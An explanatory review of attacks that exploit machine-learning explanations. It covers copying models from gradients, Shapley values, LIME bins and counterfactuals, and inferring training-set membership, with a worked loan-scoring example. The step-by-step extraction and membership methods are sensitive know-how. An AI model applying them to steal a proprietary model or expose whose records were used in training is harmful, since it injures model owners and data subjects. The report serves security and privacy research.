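# Attacks on machine-learning models that use the models' own explanations

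## What does an explanation give an attacker that a prediction does not?

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. It might produce a diagnosis from a chest scan or a credit score from a loan application. The rule may consist of millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so the person affected, and even the developer, can rarely tell from the output alone why the model produced it. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for finding out. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) traces the field to the early 1990s, when researchers tried to extract readable rules from opaque models, and links its later growth to deep learning and European data-protection law.

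In this report, an explanation is any output that gives the reason for a prediction and is released with it. Developers use explanations to find errors, and people a model has turned down use them to see what they could change. Sometimes the law requires them. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) cites American rules on credit refusals and European rules on certain high-risk systems, and notes that some cloud platforms now sell explanations alongside predictions.

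An explanation is useful because it contains information about the model that the prediction lacks, and an attacker can use that information too. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) warned early on, in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, that a company offering the standard explanations for image models through a public interface would in effect be giving the model away.

### One refused application

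Take an invented lender whose model scores applicants on three features, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = 30 + 0.8 × income − 1.5 × debt + 2 × years in current job

Anyone who scores 50 or more gets the loan. Real credit models have more features and are rarely linear, but the arithmetic here is easy to check. One applicant scores 42, while the average applicant scores 57.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight in the model | Attribution |
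|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 30 | 40 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Debt (£000) | 12 | 10 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

At minimum, the lender returns a label, such as "refused". The label shows which side of the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the decision flips) the applicant is on, but not how far away the boundary is. An attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary by repeated testing. By resubmitting the form with different incomes and halving the range each time, the attacker needs ten applications to narrow the income at which the decision flips from somewhere between £30,000 and £100,000 to a band of less than £100.

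The score gives an attacker much more information. This model has four unknown numbers (three weights and a constant), so an attacker can write four equations from the scores of four suitably varied applications and solve them to recover the model exactly, without seeing any explanation.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The attributions in the table are Shapley values, which a popular method called SHAP estimates. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. In a linear model, the order makes no difference if the method treats the features as independent, and each value is the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the average. The three values add up to −15, the gap between 57 and 42. The −8 for income is not enough to determine the weight, since a weight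 of 1.6 and an average income of £35,000 would produce the same number. An attacker who knows the average can divide −8 by the applicant's distance from it to get the weight, 0.8, and an attacker who doesn't can change the income on the form and measure how much the attribution changes.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that SHAP and LIME, the other common attribution method, disclose different things. SHAP shows how much a feature matters near this applicant, but not the value at which the decision changes. LIME samples inputs around the applicant, queries the model on them and fits a simple model to the answers. It also sorts numerical features into bins and attaches its weights to the bins, so the applicant might read "income at or below £32,000: −7". By default, LIME cuts each feature at the quartiles of its background data, regardless of the lender's model,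 so £32,000 need not be a threshold in that model. The fitted local model reveals more, because it gives a rough distance to the decision boundary. Hamdache and colleagues use that distance in an attack that needs no score.

A gradient explanation is a feature attribution made from the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. (Drawn over an image, it is called a saliency map.) For the applicant it is (0.8, −1.5, 2), which means that another £1,000 of income would add 0.8 points, and so on. These numbers are the model's weights, because the gradient of a linear model equals its weights at every point. One gradient therefore reveals all the weights, and the score returned with it determines the constant. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so one gradient describes the model only near one input. Even so, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On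 the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that such explanations carry statistical information about the nearby decision boundary, enough in some cases to reveal whether the record was in the training data.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the classic example, also about a loan, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For the invented lender's applicant, the counterfactual would be £40,000, a point on the decision boundary that an attacker who saw only labels needed ten applications to approximate.

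Some people have defended counterfactuals as a way to inform applicants while keeping the overall model secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recounts this argument and disputes it on other grounds, but the small example shows that counterfactuals can also reveal the model. Suppose the lender follows the 2017 paper's suggestion that several diverse counterfactuals may help more than one, and tells the applicant that any of three changes would do: an income of £40,000, a debt of about £6,700, or seven years in the job. Because three points determine a plane, an attacker who has guessed that the model is linear can work out the lender's entire decision rule from that single reply, up to rounding. The attacker could also start from an approved application, since *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*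 (2018) proposes giving counterfactuals to successful applicants as well, to show them by how much they passed.

### What attackers do with it

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Typically, the attacker collects the target model's outputs on a set of inputs and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree, measures the attack's success. A lender could copy a rival's credit-scoring model this way without paying to develop it.

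Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can be damaging even if the attacker learns nothing else. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues give the example of a hospital's model for a rare disease, where learning that someone's record was in the training data exposes their medical history.

Model inversion means reconstructing all or part of a private record from what a model releases. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines it as recovering information about the training data, while *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as filling in what is missing from a record that someone has submitted for a prediction. Attackers have tried both. The second is possible even if the model never trained on that person's data, so protecting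 the training data does not stop it.

Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) note in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that evasion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which also looks for a small change that flips the output, but does so to interpret the model rather than deceive it. A dishonest applicant who receives the £40,000 counterfactual knows what income to falsely claim.

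Backdoor poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants examples that make the model give wrong outputs whenever a chosen pattern appears. If the lender retrains on past applications, a fraudster might add applications from good borrowers who all name the same obscure employer, and later name that employer on an application that would otherwise be rejected. An explanation can help the attacker by showing which features the model relies on.

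All of these attacks use an explanation, whereas a separate literature studies attacks on explanations, which manipulate the explanation to deceive its reader. In notation that Pachl and colleagues adapt from Baniecki and Biecek, f(x) is the model's prediction on input x and g(f, x) is the explanation. Someone attacking the explanation changes x to x′ so that g(f, x′) differs from g(f, x) while f(x′) stays about the same as f(x). A radiologist, for instance, would see the correct diagnosis with the wrong region of the scan highlighted, and might take the biopsy in the wrong place. In evasion, the attacker instead uses the explanation to find an x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x).

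The attacker can also be whoever controls the system. *SoK*, by Noppel and Wressnegger, describes fairwashing, in which that person substitutes innocent-looking explanations for a biased model's real reasons. The lender would then be deceiving the applicant. Deceptive explanations are a serious problem, but they are outside the scope of this report. In the attacks covered here, the explanation can be accurate, and greater accuracy often makes it more useful to the attacker.

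### Why "black-box" is too coarse

Security researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker can read the model's parameters and black-box if the attacker can only send queries. In *SoK*, which compares 25 studies of extraction, membership inference and inversion, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that this distinction conflates what the attacker knows about the model's internals with what the service returns.

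Milli and colleagues studied an attacker who can submit any input and receive the model's output and its exact gradient. The parameters stay on the company's server, so by the usual definition this is a black-box attack. Yet for the invented lender, one reply reveals every parameter. For a simple kind of two-layer neural network, Milli and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to reconstruct the model does not grow with the number of input features. The term "black-box" also covers an attack on a service that returns only "refused", so it is not very informative unless attacks are also separated by what the service returns.

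The terms "black-box" and "white-box" also describe explanation methods. In Noppel and Wressnegger's usage, LIME is a black-box method because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a white-box method, such as one that computes gradients, uses the model's parameters. A company can run a white-box method internally and send the resulting explanation to someone who has only black-box access to the model. That person then receives information derived from the secret parameters.

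Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to describe the full setting of an attack: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction, how the attacker receives the explanation, any data the attacker already has, and the number of queries allowed. This is more cumbersome than a single adjective, but attacks with matching descriptions can at least be compared.

### How the explanation reaches the attacker

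For the way the explanation arrives, which they call the acquisition path, Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five possibilities.

In the simplest case, the attacker gets the explanation directly from the target. For example, the attacker submits a loan application, and the lender's service returns both a decision and an explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues' method for copying a model from its counterfactuals works this way. The lender can respond by changing what the service returns.

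Switching explanations off may not be enough, because an attacker who has collected enough of the lender's decisions can train a surrogate model on them and explain the surrogate with SHAP or a gradient method. Zhao and colleagues took this approach with image classifiers that offered no explanations, and the surrogates' explanations still helped them reconstruct private images.

An attacker can also obtain an explanation meant for someone else. A customer might post the lender's report online or forward it to a broker, or a thief might take it from storage. Luo and colleagues first sent their own inputs to a service to learn how features turn into Shapley values, then used that relationship to infer other people's features from their reports. If an attacker has worked out that the invented lender gives income a weight of 0.8 and that the average income is £40,000, they can calculate from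 the −8 on a stranger's report that the stranger's income is £30,000. Query limits offer the stranger little protection, since the attacker never has to query the service about that person.

Developers and auditors have privileged access, so they can compute explanations that no public service would return. One example is self-influence, which measures how strongly a training record affects the model's error on that record. Cohen and colleagues used it to infer whether a record was in the training data. Their attack requires access to the model and its training process, so a realistic attacker would be an insider or an intruder rather than a customer.

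Finally, the owner may publish an explanation of the whole model. A lender might release a small decision tree that approximates its scoring model, to satisfy a regulator or reassure the public. Naretto and colleagues found that such a simplified model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. The lender cannot limit access to the tree or take it back after publishing it.

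The paths also differ in who fills each role. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whose record it describes, and the adversary. When the target releases explanations, the attacker often fills all three roles, submitting a form and studying the reply. With a stolen report, the caller is an honest customer, so stricter identity checks on callers would not help.

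### Marginal leakage

An attack that uses an explanation and succeeds has not thereby shown that the explanation was to blame. The four equations above recovered the lender's model from scores alone. For this reason Oksuz and colleagues propose as the baseline the same adversary without the explanation, and define marginal leakage as the difference:

$$\Delta_{XAI} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

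M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, for which higher is better (for an error measure, the sign flips). A is the attack, o is the prediction output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the query budget. Both terms have the same o, K and Q, but only one includes e.

A company deciding whether to offer explanations has already accepted the risk of publishing predictions, so it needs to know how much risk the explanations would add. This marginal leakage rarely depends on the explanation method alone. Suppose the lender already returns scores and is considering adding gradients. An attacker limited to one application can recover the whole model with the gradient but not without it, so the marginal leakage is large. If the attacker can submit four applications, the marginal leakage falls to zero, because the scores are enough to recover the model. If the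 lender returned only labels, the attacker would need many more applications to make up for not having the gradient.

This calculation isn't possible for many published attacks, because they introduce a new algorithm along with the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership attack by Liu and colleagues that used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter, and then queried the model repeatedly. A version without explanations also beat the older attacks by a wide margin, so part of the improvement came from the querying.

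Magara and colleagues tested how much explanations contribute to Autolycus, an existing extraction attack that uses SHAP or LIME to choose its next queries. Replacing the explanation's ranking of features with a random choice, while keeping the rest of the attack the same, made no difference on average. Removing LIME's bin edges reduced fidelity, by as much as 41 percentage points in one case. The formula would attribute that loss to the explanation, even though the edges are only quartiles, which an attacker can estimate from its own data. When the attacker computed quartiles from a small dataset of its own, the attack worked about as well as before. The service's edges kept a clear advantage only when the attacker's data lacked most of the classes that the model distinguishes.

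So "everything else held fixed" has to refer to the attacker's resources, not every line of the attacker's code. A program written to use explanations will do badly without them, so running it with the explanation removed gives a weak baseline and makes the explanation look more dangerous than it is. A competent attacker would rewrite the program. The second term of the formula should therefore be the best that the attacker could do with o, K and Q alone, which is harder to establish than the result of running the same program with one input missing.

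## Can explanations be used to copy a model?

How well an attacker could do without explanations is usually hard to establish, but for a linear model it can be worked out with some algebra. Suppose a service computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of an applicant's d features, w is the list of their weights and b is a constant. Copying the model from scores alone takes d + 1 queries, just as the invented lender's three-feature model took four. The attacker can submit an application and then resubmit it d times, each time raising a different feature by one unit from the original. The invented lender's refused applicant scored 42. The same form scores 42.8 with another £1,000 of income, 40.5 with another £1,000 of debt, and 44 with another year in the job. The differences from 42 are the three weights (0.8, −1.5 and 2), and the constant can then be calculated from any of the four scores.

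If the service returns a gradient with the score, an attacker can copy a linear model with one query, however many features it has. A model with 200 features would otherwise take 201 queries. Returning a probability instead of the raw score doesn't prevent this. Logistic regression converts a linear score into a probability f(x), and Milli and colleagues point out that its gradient is the weights w multiplied by f(x)(1 − f(x)). The attacker can divide the gradient by that factor to recover the weights.

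Shapley values are almost as revealing if they are exact and the method treats the features as independent. The refused applicant's attributions were −8, −3 and −4. Suppose the attacker submits a second application with an income of £50,000, a debt of £4,000 and ten years in the job, and receives +8, +9 and +10. Raising the income by £20,000 raised its attribution by 16, so the weight is 0.8 per £1,000. The same division works for the other two features, and two replies are enough to find every weight however many features the model has.

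An attacker who receives only labels has to find points on the decision boundary by trial. If each point takes ten applications, the attacker needs about 30 to recover the lender's rule, because three points determine a plane. The same method takes about 1,000 applications for a model with 100 features, and the result is still approximate. The attacker also can't learn the scale of the weights from labels, because doubling the weights, the constant and the pass mark leaves every decision unchanged, but this hardly matters if the attacker only wants to predict decisions.

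### Gradients of neural networks

Most models worth stealing are not linear, and one gradient is not enough to copy them. Milli and colleagues worked out how many replies an attacker needs for a simple case, a two-layer network with h hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x, 0)$$

Each hidden unit i computes a weighted sum of the input features, using its own list of weights A_i. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a weight w_i and adds up the results.

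While no unit switches on or off, this network is linear and its gradient stays constant. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by plus or minus w_i A_i. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and requests gradients at points along it. If the gradients at two points differ, at least one unit switches between them. The attacker keeps halving the interval until it almost certainly contains a single switch, then subtracts the gradient at one end from the gradient at the other. This gives that unit's weights, up to an unknown sign. After h such searches the attacker has every unit, and the outputs at another 2h suitably chosen points are enough to solve for the signs.

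The number of steps in each search grows with the logarithm of h, so the total grows as h log h, regardless of the number of input features, d. An attacker without gradients can run the same search by estimating each gradient from d separate outputs, because, as in the linear case, a gradient contains d numbers and an output contains only one. This multiplies the total by about d, which is 784 for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels.

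The proof assumes that the attacker knows h, can submit any input, and receives exact gradients. It also assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out any network with more hidden units than input features. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to a third layer.

For deeper networks, they used a cruder method with no guarantee. They trained one surrogate model to match both the target model's outputs and its gradients, and another to match the outputs alone. When the target was a convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. An attacker who could see only labels, rather than the model's output f(x), might need more than 1,000.

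The advantage shrinks as the target gets more complex. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy the same kind of convolutional network from 10,000 to 100. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the number needed to reach 75% accuracy only tenfold. In these experiments, the attacker knew the target's architecture. When Milli and colleagues copied VGG11 with a ResNet-18 surrogate, gradients helped very little, although copying ResNet-18 with a VGG11 surrogate kept the tenfold saving. Even VGG11 and ResNet-18 are small by current standards, so the hundredfold saving may not carry over to a large commercial model.

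Gradients seem to help most when the attacker has no realistic inputs to submit. When random noise replaced digit images, 10 gradient queries produced a surrogate with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one with 71%. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional surrogate reached 50% after 10 gradient queries. After 10,000 queries without gradients it reached 11%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

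### Copying without any data

An attacker may realistically have no suitable data, since valuable models are often trained on records that outsiders can't get. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) presents an attack for this situation. The attacker trains two networks at once, a clone of the target and a generator that turns random noise into images. In each round, the attacker submits generated images to the target, trains the clone to match the target's outputs, and trains the generator to produce images on which the clone and the target disagree. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable, as long as they expose the clone's mistakes.

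To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the disagreement L(x) would change if each pixel changed. By the chain rule this is

$$\nabla_x L = \nabla_x f \cdot \frac{\partial l}{\partial f} + \nabla_x \hat{f} \cdot \frac{\partial l}{\partial \hat{f}}$$

where f is the target, f̂ is the clone and l is the formula that measures how far apart their outputs are. The attacker can compute everything here except ∇ₓf, the target's gradient. Earlier data-free attacks estimate the missing part by nudging the image in a random direction and querying again. A service that returns gradient explanations supplies ∇ₓf exactly.

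The attacker also no longer needs queries for the nudges, but this saves little. A round takes six queries, compared with seven for DFME, the older attack that Miura and colleagues used for comparison. Most of the benefit must come from having the true gradient. DFME estimates a gradient with 3,072 components (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) from one nudge in a single direction, so its estimate is very rough.

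In the 2021 experiments, clones of a CIFAR-10 model averaged 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries with gradients and 80.6% after 20 million without. Oksuz and colleagues give slightly different figures for MEGEX in their review. With gradients, the clone reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, an eighth of the 20 million that the attack without gradients needed to reach the same accuracy. Even so, 2.5 million is a lot of queries to pay for and to make without anyone noticing. The true cost may be higher, because Miura and colleagues restarted any run whose clone was still below 40% accuracy at 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have had to pay for the failed runs too.

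Many services would show users processed gradients because raw ones make noisy pictures. Whether processing protects the model depends on the attack. Milli and colleagues found that replacing raw gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, made practically no difference to their attack. Oksuz and colleagues reported that SmoothGrad and the related method Integrated Gradients were useful for MEGEX on two simpler image datasets but less effective on CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because Milli and colleagues' attacker uses the gradient as an extra training target, for which a smoothed version is good enough, whereas MEGEX puts it into a formula that requires the true derivative.

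### From a counterfactual to the decision boundary

A counterfactual generator stops just past the decision boundary, and for a linear model the direction in which it moved also reveals the boundary's orientation. Suppose the lender's software treats £1,000 and one year as steps of equal size and finds the closest application that would pass. For the refused applicant, that is an income of about £30,930, a debt of about £10,260 and 5.32 years in the job. Measured in those steps, the changes are +0.93, −1.74 and +2.32, which are the lender's weights multiplied by 1.16. They are proportional because the shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and the weights of a linear model point in that direction. The attacker now has one point on the boundary and the boundary's orientation, which together determine the whole decision rule.

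In practice, a single counterfactual seldom reveals the orientation of the decision boundary. The software may change only one feature, round to whole years, or leave out anything an applicant cannot alter, and the reply then gives only a point on the boundary. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Otto and colleagues showed that a small number of targeted queries recovers a linear classifier's parameters exactly, under explicit assumptions about how the service picks its counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues also analysed robust counterfactuals, which are chosen to hold even if the model changes slightly.

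Decision trees have a different weakness, which is that counterfactuals can reveal their exact thresholds. A tree applies a series of tests such as "is income at least £35,000?", so every piece of its boundary is a threshold on one feature. A closest counterfactual lies right at such a threshold, so the attacker can read off the number instead of closing in on it. The threshold divides the space of applications in two, and the attacker can then query whichever part is still unexplained. Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to rebuild both single trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copies were functionally equivalent to the originals, meaning that they gave the same answer on every possible input. In many settings the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack that works without explanations.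 It relies on locally optimal counterfactuals, meaning that no closer one exists nearby, and a service that returned rough ones would not meet that requirement.

Neural networks have no such simple structure, so the attacker trains a surrogate instead. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to try this with counterfactuals, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. Their attacker submits a set of records and gets back a label and a counterfactual for each. The counterfactual is also a labelled example, because by definition it has the opposite outcome. The attacker trains the surrogate on both the records and the counterfactuals, so it learns from equal numbers of each outcome even if the service refuses nearly everyone.

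The main test used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. The target network predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The attackers differed in how much they knew about the population: the strongest had records from the same source as the training data, a weaker one knew only how each feature was distributed on its own, and the weakest submitted random values. The table gives the fidelity for attackers who did not know the network's architecture, when the service generated its counterfactuals without using training data.

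| What the attacker knows | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Each feature's distribution | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Nothing (random values) | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Across all the variants tested, attackers who knew each feature's distribution reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. Fidelity rose further when the service returned several diverse counterfactuals per query.

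Aïvodji and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack that used predictions alone. With 8,059 real records, it reached a fidelity of only 81%, lower than the attack with counterfactuals reached with 1,000 random queries. But the ordinary attack may have been weaker than it needed to be. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders in Florida, its fidelity was 71% when the surrogate had the target's architecture and 85% when the attacker tried several other architectures and kept the best. Some of the gap on Adult could therefore also come from how the surrogate learned. Each query with a counterfactual also yields two training examples, so 1,000 of these queries should be compared with 2,000 predictions.

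*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) identified and corrected a systematic error in the surrogate used in this attack. A typical query lies far from the model's boundary, while its counterfactual lies right next to it. A surrogate trained to separate the two tends to place its boundary halfway between them. If the lender refuses the applicant at £30,000 and gives £40,000 as the counterfactual, the surrogate tends to put the cut-off near £35,000. More queries gradually correct this error, but they cost money.

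Wang and colleagues' attacker instead submits the counterfactual as a new query and asks for its counterfactual. The lender approves the application at £40,000 and replies that it would have refused at, say, £39,900. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these two points and ignores the original application. Both points are close to the true boundary, on opposite sides, so a boundary drawn halfway between them is nearly correct. In their experiments, this produced high-fidelity surrogates with fewer queries than the earlier method. The attack works only if the service explains approvals as well as refusals, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon.

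### Choosing the next query

An attacker can also use explanations to choose the next query. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attack of this kind, which Magara and colleagues later tested. The attack was designed for services that return a label with a LIME or SHAP explanation but no score. Its targets were mainly simple models on tabular data, such as decision trees and logistic regressions.

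Suppose the lender's LIME explanation lists "income at or below £32,000" as the most important factor. The attacker copies the application, raises the income just past that threshold, to £32,010, and submits it. The attacker does the same for the next few factors on the list, then uses the explanation in each new reply to choose further queries. The attacker stops collecting examples of a class once it has enough, so that common outcomes don't crowd out rare ones. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a surrogate model on all the labelled applications.

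SHAP gives the attacker no edges to cross, so the attacker has to guess how far to move each feature, for instance by one standard deviation. Oksuz and colleagues call this semi-blind querying. In their experiments, attacks using SHAP generally did worse than attacks using LIME when the attacker started with the same amount of data.

On the Adult dataset, a SHAP-guided surrogate of a logistic regression agreed with the target on 99.8% of test cases after 1,000 queries. A surrogate of a decision tree trained on the same data reached 93.7%. PathFinding copied such a tree exactly but used 18,323 queries. With LIME and the logistic regression, exploring only the top feature limited agreement to 77%, while exploring the top five raised it to 95%.

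The comparisons with other attacks are less reliable. Oksuz and colleagues took the other attacks' query counts from earlier papers. They had no count for a logistic regression on the Breast Cancer dataset, so they guessed one from two other datasets and claimed a 6.4-fold reduction in queries. In a later review, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody can establish a ratio for that case. A stronger comparison is with solving for the model algebraically. The Breast Cancer dataset has 30 features and two classes, so an attacker who saw exact probabilities could convert them into linear scores and recover the whole model with 31 queries. AUTOLYCUS used 100 and came close to a perfect copy. It is therefore most useful against a service that withholds its probabilities but still provides explanations.

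AUTOLYCUS also wastes much of the explanation, because it keeps only the ranking of the features and discards the SHAP values themselves. When those values explain a linear score, two replies are enough to work out every weight. Discarding them may partly explain why a random ranking did just as well on average when Magara and colleagues tried it.

The attack fails on images. When each pixel is treated as a separate feature, the pixels get nearly equal attributions, and the edges LIME gives for any one of them mean very little. Changing the three pixels ranked most important, out of several hundred, leaves the picture looking the same and almost never changes its label, so the attacker learns nothing from the query. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that an image attack would need explanations of whole regions and a search method suited to them. Gradient attacks avoid the problem because they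 use the derivatives with respect to all the pixels at once.

### What counts as a copy

These experiments measure success in different ways, and a surrogate can score high on one measure but low on another. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the surrogate gives the true answer, and it suits a thief who wants to sell a rival service. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, even when the target is wrong. It matters more to an attacker who studies the model to attack it again, for example by searching the copy for inputs that will fool the original. Aïvodji and colleagues call the first kind of attack theft-motivated and the second reconnaissance-motivated.

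Their results on COMPAS show that a surrogate can match the target's accuracy without making the same predictions. The target correctly classified 66.3% of the people in the test set. After 100 queries, one of the surrogates correctly classified 66.2%, so it was already as good a product as the original, but it disagreed with the target on 13% of the people. After 1,000 queries, the disagreement had fallen to 7%, while accuracy had hardly changed.

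Fidelity also depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 80%. A copied decision tree can also agree with the original on every ordinary applicant while lacking a branch that only unusual applicants reach. For this reason, Khouna and colleagues also compared their trees on points drawn evenly from the whole space of inputs. A test of this kind is necessary to show that the model was recovered exactly, but not to show that a copy predicts the lender's usual decisions.

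Query counts measure the attacker's effort, but the amount of information returned by each query varies. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary reply contains ten probabilities, while a full gradient explanation, with a map for each class, contains 30,720 numbers. The service's workload can also vary, because LIME and SHAP may run the model many times to answer a single request. Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to say whether they are counting the attacker's requests or the model's evaluations. They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting one point, because an explanation's advantage can disappear as the number of queries grows, as it did with the invented lender.

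### A matched comparison

Few of these studies isolate the effect of the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues' ordinary attack had no counterfactuals but also had different training data, and AUTOLYCUS was compared with attacks that used other kinds of output. An experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer to measuring marginal leakage directly. Their attacker trains one surrogate to reproduce both the target's predictions and its explanations, so removing the explanation task leaves the same attack with predictions only. Oksuz and colleagues, who call this one of the cleaner comparisons, report that explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

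Yan and colleagues tried four attribution methods, so these figures may be the best of the four rather than typical gains. The pattern is still plausible, because digits and clothing are easy to classify and a surrogate trained on predictions alone probably does so well that explanations can add little. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for models that classify graphs, such as the structures of molecules. On one dataset, adding explanations to an attack based on predictions raised its fidelity by 11.59 percentage points, though the gain varied with the model and the explanation method.

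Gains of this size are far less dramatic than a hundredfold reduction in queries, but the two are compatible. A surrogate may be only a few points behind at a given number of queries and still need many more to catch up.

Even a matched comparison can overstate how much the released explanation contributed. In another study, Yan and colleagues had the attacker derive explanations without the target's help. These preserved part of the advantage, so that part did not depend on additional information leaked by the released explanations.

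## Can explanations reveal whose records trained a model?

Membership inference can harm the people whose records trained a model, whereas copying a model harms its owner. Here the attacker wants to know how far a particular record lies from the decision boundary. Many models overfit, learning details of their training records that don't carry over to new ones. An overfitted model is more confident about the records it trained on (members) than about similar records outside its training data (non-members), because training has pushed the boundary away from the members.

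Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that overfits, and two applicants have similar finances. The first applicant's record was in the training data, and the network gives her a 99% chance of repaying. The second applicant's record was not, and the network gives him a 70% chance. Assume that near each of them the network behaves like a logistic regression with the old weights (0.8, −1.5 and 2). The factor f(x)(1 − f(x)), which scales those weights in the gradient, is then 0.0099 for the first applicant and 0.21 for the second. The second applicant's gradient is about 21 times as large, which means that small changes to his application would alter the prediction much more.

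### A threshold on the gradient

Shokri and colleagues turned this difference into an attack. They measured the variance of a gradient v with n components as

$$Var(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - \mu)^2$$

where μ is the average of the components. For the two applicants it comes to about 0.0006 and 0.28.

To choose a variance threshold, the attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains a shadow model on half of it. The attacker knows which records were used for training, so they can find the threshold that best separates the two halves. They then submit each record of interest to the target, compute the variance of the returned gradient, and call the record a member if the variance is at or below the threshold. They don't need the record's true label or the model's score, but they need to know the target's architecture and training settings. With three shadow models, the threshold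 was nearly as good as the best possible one.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, always with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
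| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The Hospital and Adult models hardly overfitted, and on those datasets even an attacker who knew the model's exact error on each record did no better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 model overfitted more than any other, but the gradient attack still failed because gradient variance differs so much from one photograph to the next that it hides the effect of membership.

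The number of features also matters. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no correlation between gradient size and membership below about 100 features. The correlation appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened with more features as the model became unable to learn even its training data. With few features, the training records lie close together, and the model's decision boundary can bend only slightly around any one of them.

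Explanations may add little risk when a service already returns scores. Shokri and colleagues trained attack networks on explanations, predictions and errors together, but these networks did no better than an attack that used only the most informative of the three. The gradient is most useful to an attacker when the service withholds its scores.

The attack also failed completely against SmoothGrad and LIME. Shokri and colleagues suspected that the altered inputs both methods use fall outside the range of realistic data, where the model's behaviour has little to do with its training records. If so, the explanations protect privacy because they describe the model badly. However, the LIME test was small because LIME is slow to compute. The target models were trained on only 1,000 records, and in that setting the gradient attack also failed on Purchase.

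### When the explanation is a training record

Some explanations directly reveal whose records trained the model. A method by Koh and Liang explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. A record's influence is how much the model's error on the query would change if the developer retrained the model without that record. Because a training record tends to influence its own prediction, an attacker can submit someone's record and check whether the explanation lists it. If it does, the attacker can be certain that the person's record is in the training data.

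Shokri and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions with about 2,000 training records each. When each explanation listed five training records, the list included the queried record for 21% of members in Adult, 24% in a set of dog and fish photographs, and 63% in Hospital. Unusual records were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the Hospital data, and all of them were exposed. But in Adult, only 1% of people under 20 were exposed, although they too were a minority. Nearly all of them earned less than $50,000, so the model could learn the pattern without relying on any one person.

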